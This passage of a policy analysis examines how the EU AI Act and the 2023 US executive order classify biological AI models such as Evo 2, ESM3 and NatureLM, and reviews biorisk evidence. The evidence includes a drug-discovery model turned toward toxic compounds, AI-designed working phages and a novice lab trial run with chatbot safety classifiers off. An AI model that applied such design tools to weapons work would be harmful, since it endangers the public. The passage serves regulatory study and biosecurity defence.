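The review also reports that Evo 2 can pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request, and that it did so better than text models of similar size from the Qwen3 family. Many researchers had assumed that language models had this ability because of the nature of human language. The finding bears directly on the Commission's reasoning, because it means a user can set a genome model a task that its developers never planned. That ability is one of the main reasons for calling chatbots general.

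However, Evo 2 can only do tasks that can be expressed in DNA, and few people outside genetics have such tasks. A regulator who accepts generality within one field would have a stronger case for calling Evo 2 general-purpose than for calling ESM3 general-purpose. A regulator who requires several fields could object that medicine and cattle breeding, though different industries, use Evo 2 for the same science.

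### Whether a free release is a commercial activity

Duties would also depend on whether the Arc Institute released Evo 2 in the course of a commercial activity. The institute published the weights and training data for free with a scientific paper, and it sells no version of the model. It could also cite the Commission's footnote that sets aside models from research non-profits.

There are two arguments that Evo 2 was released commercially. First, one test in the Blue Guide is how regularly a body supplies its products, and Arc Institute supplies models often. It had released earlier versions of Evo, and its website now also offers models of how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes. Users had downloaded the Evo 2 models from Hugging Face more than 100,000 times by March 2026. Second, NVIDIA helped to develop Evo 2 and sells the processors that such models run on. In Arc Institute's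 *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, an NVIDIA director praises the institute for releasing the model's capabilities broadly. A court could see NVIDIA's part as commercial even if the institute's was not, though the provider would normally be whoever coordinated the project. The institute's own release looks more like academic publication than trade.

If a court decided otherwise, the institute might turn to the Act's exclusion for models made solely for research. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, doubt this would work. They read the exclusion as covering only "putting into service", which means supplying a system for first use directly to its user or using it in-house. Uploading a model publicly is a different act, placing it on the market. They also argue that uploading might not count as research, because a dictionary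 defines research as systematic inquiry, and a scientist can finish an inquiry without publishing the files.

The dictionary argument is weak because, as Wernick and Meding acknowledge, the leading machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models, partly so that others can build on them. Their narrow reading of "putting into service" also has a problem. The Act defines that phrase only for AI systems, but the exclusion explicitly mentions models too, and it would do little for models if only systems could be put into service. Their point about sole purpose is stronger. They note that research with private partners can drift into product development at no identifiable moment, and NVIDIA is a private partner in Evo 2.

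Suppose Evo 2 counted as general-purpose and no exclusion applied. Arc Institute calls the model "fully open", and if its licence meets the Commission's conditions, the provider would have to produce only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The summary would add little, because anyone can already download the dataset. Evo 2 was released before August 2025, so the provider would have until August 2027 to produce both documents.

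### NatureLM and its English interface

*Nature Language Model* (2025) describes how Microsoft Research AI for Science built NatureLM from language models that other companies had trained. The team made an 8-billion-parameter version from Meta's Llama 3 8B and a 46.7-billion-parameter version from Mixtral 8x7B, by the French company Mistral AI. It trained these further on 143.8 billion tokens, about 45% of them proteins, 19% RNA, 14% DNA, 10% ordinary text and 3% small molecules. Materials made up a tiny fraction, and most of the remaining 9% mixed text with scientific sequences, such as articles in which a program had inserted a drug's chemical formula next to its name.

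The team then trained the models on about 5.1 million pairs of instructions and answers. About 43% of the pairs were general text, which the team included so that the models would keep their ordinary language ability.

As a result, a user can ask in English for a molecule with certain properties, or supply a protein and ask for a compound that might bind to it. *Speaking the Language of Science* (2026), which introduces a newer science model, calls natural language a "universal interface" that turns tasks from different sciences into instructions and responses. It also identifies a weakness in this approach, which is that biology and chemistry have far less data than ordinary language does.

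*Nature Language Model* compares the versions on 22 categories of task. In one test, models had to translate between two standard ways of writing a molecule, a string of symbols and a systematic name. The largest version found the right name within five tries for 60.7% of the strings, against 56.5% for a specialised program and none for GPT-4. In the opposite direction it scored 70.4%, slightly below the specialised program's 73.5%.

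NatureLM's general English is much poorer. When the team asked for a review of a recent science-fiction film, it produced one sentence saying the film was still worth seeing, while Mixtral produced a full review of *Interstellar*. When asked for a ten-unit protein fragment that would bind to a target in cancer treatment, NatureLM produced one with 45 units. Microsoft Research says on the model's download page that NatureLM is "not a general-purpose language model" and is not meant for summarising text or answering general questions.

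That statement does not settle NatureLM's legal status, because the Act's definition depends on what a model can do. NatureLM generates text, so it meets the output condition. Whether it meets the compute condition depends on whether the compute that Meta and Mistral AI used also counts. The Commission's rule counts operations that update the model's parameters. The natural reading is that this includes the earlier compute, because Microsoft started from parameters that those companies had trained. Llama 3 8B would have passed 10²³ FLOP after about 2.1 trillion tokens, fewer than the Commission's reference list gives for any language model. The 8-billion-parameter NatureLM therefore almost certainly meets both conditions.

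Microsoft could still argue that the model is narrow in practice, but this would be harder than for ESM3. NatureLM's tasks come from molecular biology, drug chemistry and materials science, and its results are competitive with specialised programs in several of them. A regulator looking for breadth across fields can find some here, even without counting the poor film reviews.

The smallest NatureLM fails the test on compute alone. Microsoft trained this 1-billion-parameter version from scratch, first on 300 billion tokens of text and then on the scientific data. This took about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 3% of the threshold. The model writes English and does the same kinds of task as the larger versions, though usually less well.

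### The one-third rule for modified models

Even if the larger versions of NatureLM are general-purpose, Microsoft may not be their provider. Thousands of companies adapt other developers' models, and the European Commission did not want each of them to take on a provider's duties. It considers a company that modifies a model to be the provider of the result only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission treats a change as significant if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

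A company that does not know the base model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a fixed number instead. This is a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for a base model without systemic risk, and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for one with systemic risk.

For NatureLM, the first calculation is simpler than it looks. The modified model has almost the same number of parameters as the original, so the parameters cancel out:

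(6 × *P* × *D* new) ÷ (6 × *P* × *D* original) = *D* new ÷ *D* original

Microsoft would thus have to train on more than a third as many tokens as Meta used to train the base model, Llama 3 8B. One pass through Microsoft's data is 143.8 billion tokens, which is more than a third only if Meta used fewer than about 430 billion. The smallest token count for a language model on the Commission's list is 3.3 trillion. If Meta used that many, one pass would be about 4% of its total, and Microsoft would need eight passes to exceed a third. The paper does not report the number of passes.

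The table uses the fixed number because Microsoft may not have been able to estimate the original compute. It assumes one pass through the scientific data and leaves out the later training on instructions.

| Model | Starting point | Compute added by its developer (FLOP) | Writes English | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | None | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | No | Outside the criterion |
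| NatureLM, 1 billion | None | 2.7 × 10²¹ | Yes | Outside the criterion |
| NatureLM, 8 billion | Llama 3 8B | 6.9 × 10²¹ | Yes | Microsoft is probably not the provider |
| NatureLM, 46.7 billion | Mixtral 8x7B | 1.1 × 10²² or 4.0 × 10²² | Yes | Uncertain |

The last row has two figures because Mixtral is a mixture of experts, a model with eight sub-networks that uses only some of them for each token. With all 46.7 billion parameters in the formula, one pass takes 4.0 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the fixed number. LabIndex's catalogue entry *Nature Language Model (NatureLM)* lists 13 billion parameters as active at any one time, which gives 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, a third of the fixed number. The second figure is better because inactive parameters use no compute and the Commission offers its formula only for dense models.

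A few more passes would change the answer, though. Microsoft used 256 of NVIDIA's H100 processors for this version. At the processor speed the Commission assumes and 50% utilisation, they would reach the threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP in about three days. The paper does not give the run's length, so outsiders cannot tell whether it reached the threshold.

### Small changes in compute, large changes in ability

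The European Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly, and the figures for NatureLM suggest that much smaller ones can too. The team had each model generate molecules and measured what share of the valid ones were distinct. Before the scientific training, the share was 35.1% for both Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. Afterwards, it was 96.6% for Llama and 98.8% for Mixtral.

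Microsoft could therefore count as the provider under the main test, a significant change in capabilities, even though it doesn't meet the one-third criterion, which is only an indication. The Blue Guide supports this because it allows a product to count as new after important changes that aim to modify its "original performance, purpose or type", and NatureLM has a different purpose from the chat models it came from. The Commission has not said how it would treat a small modification with large effects. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the one-third criterion and calls the criterion mainly forward-looking.

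The Commission made the threshold relative so that it would treat large and small models alike, since training on the same new data takes more compute for a larger model. This works for models of different sizes but not for models originally trained on different amounts of data. The models on the Commission's list were trained on between 3.3 trillion and 36 trillion tokens. Microsoft's scientific data would add 4% to the smallest of these totals and 0.4% to the largest, although the new scientific knowledge is the same.

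If Microsoft did become the provider, its duties would cover only its own modification. It would have to document the scientific training and summarise the 143.8 billion tokens, but not the text that Meta or Mistral AI had used. The open-source exemption would probably remove the documentation duty as well, because Microsoft Research releases the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. The page that gives the licence also says that the model is "being released for research purposes only". If that were a condition of the licence, it would end the exemption, though it could help Microsoft claim the research exclusion. According to Wernick and Meding, legal commentators accept that a company's research unit can sometimes do scientific research in the Act's sense, with Google Health as an example. But the MIT licence makes it harder to show that research is the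 model's sole purpose, because it allows commercial use.

### How an interface and a base model change the result

Evo 2 used about 67 times the minimum compute that would have made Microsoft the presumed provider under the fixed number, counting only the compute each developer used itself. It still falls outside the criterion because it cannot generate text. If another team joined Evo 2 to a language model and trained the two together, so that the combined model answered questions about genomes in English, the result would meet the output condition, even if it were no better at designing DNA. Adding a chat program that only passed requests to Evo 2 would not make Evo 2 meet the condition, which concerns what the model itself generates.

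Who develops the model matters as much, even if the resulting weights are identical. If Meta had added the scientific data to Llama 3 8B itself, or paid Microsoft to do it, the Commission would have regarded the result as the same model, and Meta would have had to update its documentation and training data summary to cover the new material. Because Microsoft did the work independently, Microsoft may have no obligations, and Meta does not have to describe data it never handled.

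The reason for this difference is that Meta already has compliance staff and documentation for the model, while a small company that adapts Llama has neither. But this reason is weak when the company adapting Llama is Microsoft. None of the conditions that decide these cases, from the language of the output to the threshold of one third of the original compute, involves a test of what the model can do with a protein or a genome.

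### Safeguards that the developers chose

For safety reasons, the developers of Evo 2 left out of its training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and therefore all viruses that infect people. They kept viruses that infect only bacteria. Researchers hope to use these viruses against antibiotic-resistant infections, and people have since used Evo 2 to design working ones.

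Arc Institute reports that the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses and making predictions about them, as the developers intended. When testers tried to make it generate proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random". These are the developers' own tests, and the institute says that future models will need further safety work as they become more capable. The exclusion also makes the model less helpful to scientists who study human viruses to make vaccines. Anyone with a model's open weights can train it further on new data, so the exclusion is a weaker safeguard for versions that others make from the released model.

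NatureLM's safeguards are mostly statements about who should use it and for what. Microsoft Research says the model is not intended for uses that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that people without expert knowledge should not use it. The MIT licence contains no such limits, so a user who ignores these statements does not break the licence. The paper describes a filter on the scientific articles in the training data, but it was meant to remove badly written sentences.

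The ordinary duties on general-purpose models would not have required either developer to do more, because they make a provider summarise its training data but not exclude any of it. As long as genome models stay outside the definition, the Arc Institute could train its next one on human virus genomes without breaching the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

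## How hazardous the excluded models are

The European definition leaves out most narrow scientific models. How much this matters depends on what such a model could add to an attack. Researchers cannot ethically settle that by using a model to make a weapon, so they have instead listed molecules without making them, built viruses that cannot infect people, rated published tools and watched novices work in a laboratory.

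### A drug-discovery program set to look for poisons

Scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that uses AI to search for medicines, had to prepare a conference talk on how people might misuse such software, so they tried misusing their own. According to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), they made a couple of changes to a molecule generator they had built for drug discovery so that it favoured toxic compounds, and it produced designs for deadly compounds in under six hours. Suuberg's *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (2022) puts the number of candidates at 40,000.

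The scientists presented the work at Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference on research trends that might threaten national security. They then published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as a short commentary, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). In it, they called their employer "one very small company in a universe of many hundreds" using such software and asked how many of the others had thought about misuse. They also briefed the White House's science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

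The program used in the experiment is harder to bring under the AI Act than ESM3 or Evo 2. It proposed molecules and generated no language, so it fails the output condition of the Commission's test. The company that trained it was very small and probably used far less than 10²³ FLOP. Even a regulator who accepted generality within one field would struggle to include it, because designing small molecules to a specification is nearly a single task. The commentary therefore shows that a model can be hazardous without being large or broad.

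The program's list of 40,000 molecules is limited evidence of how hazardous it is. Nobody made any of the molecules. Each was only a software prediction, which might be wrong, and the molecule might be unstable or too difficult to make. The figure of 40,000 shows how quickly the program could generate candidates, and nobody knows how many would work as weapons.

von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, dismissed the "unreasonable spectre" of AI inventing chemical warfare agents, on the grounds that the world already has enough of them. That is a good reply to anyone who claims the program gave attackers something they lacked, since a person set on poisoning people does not need a new molecule. It does not answer the point about the hundreds of other companies, which was that developers of ordinary research software had not asked what else it could do.

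### Sixteen working viruses

The toxicity experiment ended with a list on a computer, but in September 2025 a team led by Brian Hie, of Stanford University and the Arc Institute, reported that it had built genomes its models designed. The team used Evo 2 and an earlier model, Evo 1, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and do not infect people, animals or plants. Science News reported in *AI generated its first working genome* that other scientists had not yet reviewed the work. *Science* published the reviewed version in August 2026 as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues.

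The researchers used a well-studied natural phage as their template. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that the models generated thousands of candidate genomes, which the team filtered down to nearly 300. The team built 285 of these, and 16 produced phages that reproduced and killed bacteria. Some of the 16 outcompeted the template in the laboratory, and a mixture of them killed bacteria that had become resistant to the template.

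ESM3's best-known product was a single protein. A virus needs several genes that work together, so designing a functioning genome is a harder test of what a model has learned. King and colleagues also found that one of the new phages packages its DNA with a protein from a distant evolutionary relative, so the model had evidently done more than make small changes to the template.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Patrick Cai, a geneticist at the University of Manchester, called the work an important milestone and pointed out that these genomes are relatively small. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of unpublished papers, admired the laboratory work but complained that the paper's first version had no explicit baselines. Without them, readers cannot tell how many working phages the team could have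 made with simpler software or its own knowledge of the template, so it is uncertain how much the models contributed.

The result also does not carry over directly to human viruses, which Evo 2's developers left out of its training. The team were specialists with a good laboratory, and a design still has to be made into physical DNA, assembled correctly and tested. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* argues that each of those stages is also a chance to reduce the risk. For the first stage, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, writing in *Science* alongside the study, called for a law requiring companies that make genetic material to order to screen requests for dangerous sequences, instead of leaving screening voluntary, Xinhua reports. Such a law would apply regardless of how the AI Act classified the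 model that produced the design.

What the work does establish is that a model outside the Commission's criterion can write the whole genome of a working virus.

### How many tools raise concern

Two experiments cannot show whether hazardous models are common. The broadest attempt to find out is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, produced in 2025 by RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the researchers defined eight categories of tool, from protein engineering to experiment planning, and found 1,131 tools. They picked 57 of the most advanced and scored each on its maturity, availability and misusable capabilities.

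RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gave 13 of the 57 tools, or 23%, its top rating, Red, which means high concern. Another 15 were Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action. A post on the science-blog archive Rogue Scholar (2026) reports that 61.5% of the Red tools are fully open source, which works out to eight of the 13.

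The 23% applies only to tools the researchers chose for being advanced, so it does not represent biological tools in general. The 13 Red tools are about 1% of the 1,131. The true share could be higher, since the researchers did not score the other 1,074, but the ratings fit Halstead's view that most biological tools carry limited risk. The industry partly shares this view. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, mostly sets aside tools for harmless classification or quality control and concentrates on tools that help design or engineer something.

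The open-source share also needs careful interpretation. There are only 13 tools, so reclassifying one changes the share by almost eight percentage points. More importantly, the score includes availability. If two tools have the same abilities, the one that is free to download should score higher, so it is unsurprising that many of the top-rated tools are open. The share is still useful for questions about release, because it means that most of the tools of greatest concern can no longer be recalled.

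Nobody outside the project can check the ratings. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper written at a hackathon, that protein engineering had the most tools needing immediate action, but that the Index does not name the 57 tools. They assume the names were left out deliberately, to avoid showing attackers which tools to look for. This is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether ESM3 or Evo 2 was among the 57, or whether any Red tool would meet the Commission's criterion. The Index is also a first sorting, which Zakaria presents as a way to choose which tools deserve deeper assessment.

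She does say that developers can build many of these tools with modest computing resources and open data, which is a problem for a legal test that starts from training compute. The tools come from 76 countries, and most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so any fixed list would quickly go out of date.

RAND is now developing a successor, an observatory that would continuously track and rate new tools. It plans a public website with summaries, more detailed assessments for trusted governments, and a calculator that developers could use to estimate the risk of their own tools. RAND does not appear to have published any new ratings yet.

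The European Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, surveyed 480 biological AI systems in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), which does not state the Commission's official position, reports that frameworks for assessing the misuse potential of such models are still under development. An official who wanted to identify the hazardous models today could use the Index's scoring method, but there is no settled standard.

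### Whether a better design helps an attacker

A tool can receive a high rating for what it designs and still make little difference to an attacker who cannot build the result. Researchers on both sides of this question use the biological risk chain, a framework that Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson set out in 2020. It divides an attack into steps that the attacker must all complete, from forming the intention to cause harm, through designing, building and testing an agent, to releasing it.

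Qureshi and colleagues judged how plausible it was that ESM3 could make each step in a seven-step chain easier. They concluded that it might help with four steps: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. To avoid suggesting precision they did not have, they used three ratings, "likely", "realistic possibility" and "unlikely", from the scale that British intelligence analysts use for uncertain judgements.

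They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and based on ESM3's documentation rather than on measurements. They also acknowledge that their chain treats acquiring materials, getting access to a laboratory and avoiding detection as a single step, although these remain significant obstacles. The documentation covers the whole ESM3 family, so it may also overstate the capabilities of the small open version they chose to analyse.

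They care about partial help because, if an attack needs every step to succeed and the steps are independent, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. In an invented example where each of the seven steps has a 50% chance, the whole attack has a 0.5⁷ chance of success, or about 0.8%. If a tool raises four of the steps to 60%, the chance becomes 0.5³ × 0.6⁴, or about 1.6%, so the attack is about twice as likely to succeed even though no single step became easy.

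The same arithmetic shows why others are less worried. Suppose an unskilled attacker has only a 1% chance of building the agent, and the tool raises this to 1.2%. The overall chance of success still doubles, but from under 2 in 10,000 to just over 3 in 10,000. Whether that matters depends on how many people try and how bad a success would be. Qureshi and colleagues cite a mathematical result by Sandberg and Nelson, which assumes that attackers follow a power law, with very many weak attackers for each strong one. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that helping the weak ones is a serious concern.

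The fullest sceptical case comes from Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They work at universities, a research institute and AI companies, including Cohere and Mistral AI. They reviewed the published evidence and found that it did not support the popular concern. Their argument about biological tools has three main strands:

- **Performance.** The tools fall short even at their intended jobs. Several studies found that structures predicted by AlphaFold worked less well in drug design than structures measured in a laboratory.
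- **Skill and materials.** Using a design takes training, equipment and a great deal of practical know-how that nobody writes down. Some estimates put the number of people with the necessary skills and access at only 30,000 worldwide. Scientists from the Soviet weapons programme described how complicated it was to produce even a new strain of bacteria.
- **Data.** Biological data are expensive to produce and often proprietary, so the tools should improve less steadily than other kinds of AI. Developers can also withhold data on dangerous organisms.

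They add that there were no known cases of anyone using a biological tool to cause harm. This is reassuring about common harms, but the main fear is a single successful misuse, and the lack of known cases is little evidence against such a rare event.

The phage work came out after the paper and weakens its argument that these models fall short at their core task. A model that writes a functioning genome can do that task, even if only one design in 18 works. The paper's argument about expertise still holds, because a specialist team made the phages and nothing in the study suggests that an untrained person could have.

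Qureshi and colleagues answer that the sceptics demand too much by requiring a tool to change the risk chain on its own before they count it as a risk. But Peppin and colleagues ask only that researchers study how tools interact with every step and compare what people can do with them to what they can already do without them. The two papers disagree less than they appear to, since Peppin and colleagues call harm from AI in biology "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and say that dismissing the possibility would be irresponsible. They also recommend focusing on models built or specially trained for biology, rather than on all general-purpose models. A law that followed this advice would have almost the opposite scope to the AI Act.

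### More attackers or worse attacks

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of danger as one. A model can lower the barrier, so that more people can attempt an attack, or raise the ceiling, so that the worst attack becomes worse. Halstead associated chatbots with the barrier and some biological tools with the ceiling, and others make the same distinction. *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025), a post by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, cites the 16 designed viruses as evidence that tools are raising the ceiling. Those viruses infect bacteria, so they are evidence only by analogy.

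The division is not strict. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center consider lower barriers the most immediate danger, and name both language models and open-source biological tools as causes. Zakaria warns that connecting a biological tool to a general-purpose model, which can plan the work and run the tool repeatedly, could make the tool usable by people who could not have managed alone. In an exercise that NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, ran about a fictional pandemic, experts judged that AI was lowering barriers and raising the ceiling at once. Their judgment is informed opinion, given in response to an invented scenario.

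There is now an experiment on the barrier. Earlier studies mostly had people plan an attack on paper, and those that Peppin and colleagues reviewed found no statistically significant gain from chatbots over the internet alone. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had 153 people with almost no laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

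Participants received training only in safety and, before random assignment to groups, in how to use chatbots. They attempted five tasks, three of which made up the core of the process for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus in the study was harmless. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

| Result | With chatbots | Internet only | P value |
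|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of seeing a gain at least this large if the chatbots made no difference. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, so the main result does not show a benefit and the result for cells is borderline. The chatbot group did lead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked. However, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which fits the sceptics' point about practical know-how.

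The trial was too small to show reliably whether chatbots help. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to finish the core tasks, but hardly anyone did. With so few successes, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact and estimated that chatbots make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

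Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier than an attacker's. But they were inexperienced users of chatbots from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build such chatbots, helped fund the trial and had one representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

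No comparable trial exists for biological tools, and the novice trial is weak evidence about them. Its participants had general chatbots, while a model such as Evo 2 is meant for people who already know what to do with a genome. A lack of laboratory skill, the main obstacle sceptics cite, stops novices but not the roughly 30,000 people thought to have that skill. For them, the relevant question is whether a tool lets them make something more dangerous than they could have made before.

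For this group, sceptics respond that even state programmes with experts and money found it hard to give a pathogen the properties they wanted, and that a danger so few people could pose is easier to monitor. These are fair points, but design models are meant to make those properties easier to achieve.

Researchers could safely test how much design models help experts by giving some teams of trained biologists a design model, having others use their usual methods, and comparing their results on a harmless task, such as designing a better phage. The teams using their usual methods would provide the baseline that the reviewer found missing from the phage study. The European definition covers the chatbots, for which a trial found at most a modest benefit to novices, but generally leaves out the design models, whose benefit to experts nobody has yet measured.

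## The 2023 United States order, which counted biological models separately

In October 2023, while EU negotiators were still arguing over their definition, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it. The order's definition of broad models left out nearly all biological models, but it covered some of them through a separate compute threshold, a thousand times lower than the one for other models.

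### A definition that requires both breadth and hazard

The order's main term was "dual-use foundation model". Under the text in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a model had to meet five conditions:

- its developer trained it on "broad data";
- it "generally uses self-supervision";
- it has "at least tens of billions of parameters";
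- people can apply it "across a wide range of contexts";
- it performs very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to block users' access to the dangerous ability.

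The AI Act's definition has no equivalent of the order's fifth condition, a hazard test. Breadth is a poor guide to how bad a misuse could be, but the hazard test did not solve this problem because the word "and" joined the five conditions, so the test could only remove models from the class. Neither a broad, harmless chatbot nor a narrow, dangerous model qualified. If the drafters had written "or" before the last condition, the definition could have covered a hazardous protein model of any size.

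The order's other conditions were also stricter than the European ones. It required broad data, a condition that the AI Act's negotiators dropped from Parliament's version. It also required tens of billions of parameters, while Recital 98 of the Act treats a billion as a sign of generality. Commentary from the think tank CNAS (2023) took the order's term to refer to highly capable general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

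### Two thresholds for reporting

The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", and to set technical conditions for deciding which models were subject to this duty. Until it did so, the duty applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations;
- any model trained with more than 10²³ operations, "using primarily biological sequence data".

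The order counted operations on whole numbers as well as floating-point operations, but this makes little difference to the models discussed here.

The order's first threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, is ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The second, 10²³ FLOP, is the number that the European Commission later chose for its general test, but the two tests have almost opposite effects. A protein model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP falls outside the Commission's criterion because it doesn't generate language, but it had to be reported under the American order because of the data it learned from. A chatbot trained with 10²⁴ FLOP did not have to be reported.

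Neither threshold required anyone to measure how broad or hazardous a model was. For biological models, the order used the type of training data as a rough proxy for hazard.

### Whether the thresholds fit the definition

A strict reader could argue that the biological threshold had no effect. Companies had to report information about dual-use foundation models, which the order defined as trained on "broad data". A model trained mainly on proteins or DNA would not fit that definition, so its developer would have nothing to report.

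The case for treating the threshold as independent of the definition is stronger. The order applied the reporting requirements to "any model" above either number. If a biological model also had to meet the definition, the second threshold would have covered almost nothing, and lawyers generally avoid interpretations that make a provision pointless. The word "potential" also suggests that a company might have to report before anyone had established whether its model met the definition.

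Conversely, a model trained on text and proteins with 10²⁵ FLOP could meet all five conditions of the definition without its developer having to report it, because it was below the general reporting threshold and its data were not primarily biological.

The order was workable but untidy, because its drafters evidently wanted information about large biological models but attached the requirement to a duty written for broad models. The only biological topic it named for test results was whether a model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors, a question that suits chatbots better than biological design models.

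### The order applied to three models

The table applies the definition and the thresholds to the largest ESM3, the larger Evo 2 and the small molecule generator that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals tested for misuse.

| Model | Dual-use foundation model? | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the biological threshold? | Above the general threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Probably not: protein data only | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Yes, almost 11 times | No, about 1% of it |
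| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Probably not: DNA data only | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes, about 22 times | No, about 2% of it |
| Small molecule generator | No: too small and too narrow | Probably far below 10²³ | No | No |

ESM3 and Evo 2 meet the conditions on size and self-supervision. Evo 2 is more likely to meet the condition on broad data, because it was trained on genomes from organisms as different as bacteria and humans, but it still learned from one kind of data. Nobody has publicly shown that either model performs very well at a dangerous task, so they might fail the fifth condition too. The order's biological threshold applied whether or not a model met these conditions.

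EvolutionaryScale launched ESM3 in June 2024, while the order was in force. The company could have questioned whether the training data were "primarily" sequences, since ESM3 also learned from protein shapes and function keywords, but sequences made up most of the data. The Arc Institute released Evo 2 a month after the order ended. The reporting duty may still have applied to Evo 2 before the order ended, because it covered ongoing and planned training.

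The gap is largest for chemical models. The order lists chemical weapons first among the weapons it names, but its lower threshold covered only biological sequences. A developer of a model for small molecules therefore had no duty below 10²⁶ FLOP, and no realistic chemical model of the time would have come near that figure.

### How many biological models were near the threshold

In early 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI surveyed nearly a hundred models in *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* and found one above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained this protein model, which has 100 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The European Commission's formula puts its training compute at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, six times the threshold and the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

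More than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. They included Meta's 15-billion-parameter ESM2, a predecessor of ESM3, and the Nucleotide Transformer, a DNA model. Training compute for biological models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over the previous six years, so a developer that had trained a model with 10²² FLOP could expect its next one to reach the threshold about a year later. ESM3 passed it within months of the count.

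The order was therefore well timed to cover the next generation of large models, although almost all existing ones fell below its threshold. The one model above the threshold was Chinese, and the reporting rules Commerce later proposed covered only people and organisations in the United States or subject to its laws.

Epoch AI also pointed to models trained on mixed data. Galactica, a language model with 120 billion parameters, was trained using more than 10²³ operations, partly on databases of proteins and genes. Because most of its data were text, the biological threshold probably did not apply to it.

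Larger models could take in far more biology in the same way. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP typically learns from about ten trillion tokens. Public databases held roughly seven billion protein sequences, or about two trillion tokens at the average of some 280 per protein in ESM3's data. A developer could include all of them, and only one-fifth of the training data would be biological. Epoch AI warned that such models might match or exceed smaller ones that had to be reported. Whether they would depends on how well a model learns biology alongside text, which token counts don't measure.

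The 8-billion-parameter NatureLM would probably not have had to be reported either. One pass through Microsoft's scientific data took far less than the order's 10²³ FLOP threshold for biological models. If Meta's original training of the base model also counted, most of the data would be text, so that threshold would not apply.

### Reports to the government, but no licence to release

A company covered by the order had to tell the government what it was training, who owned the weights and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for harmful abilities, and describe what it had done in response. Until the government published guidance on such tests, the company had to report only the relevant tests it had chosen to run. The company didn't need permission to release a model or publish its weights, even if the results were worrying.

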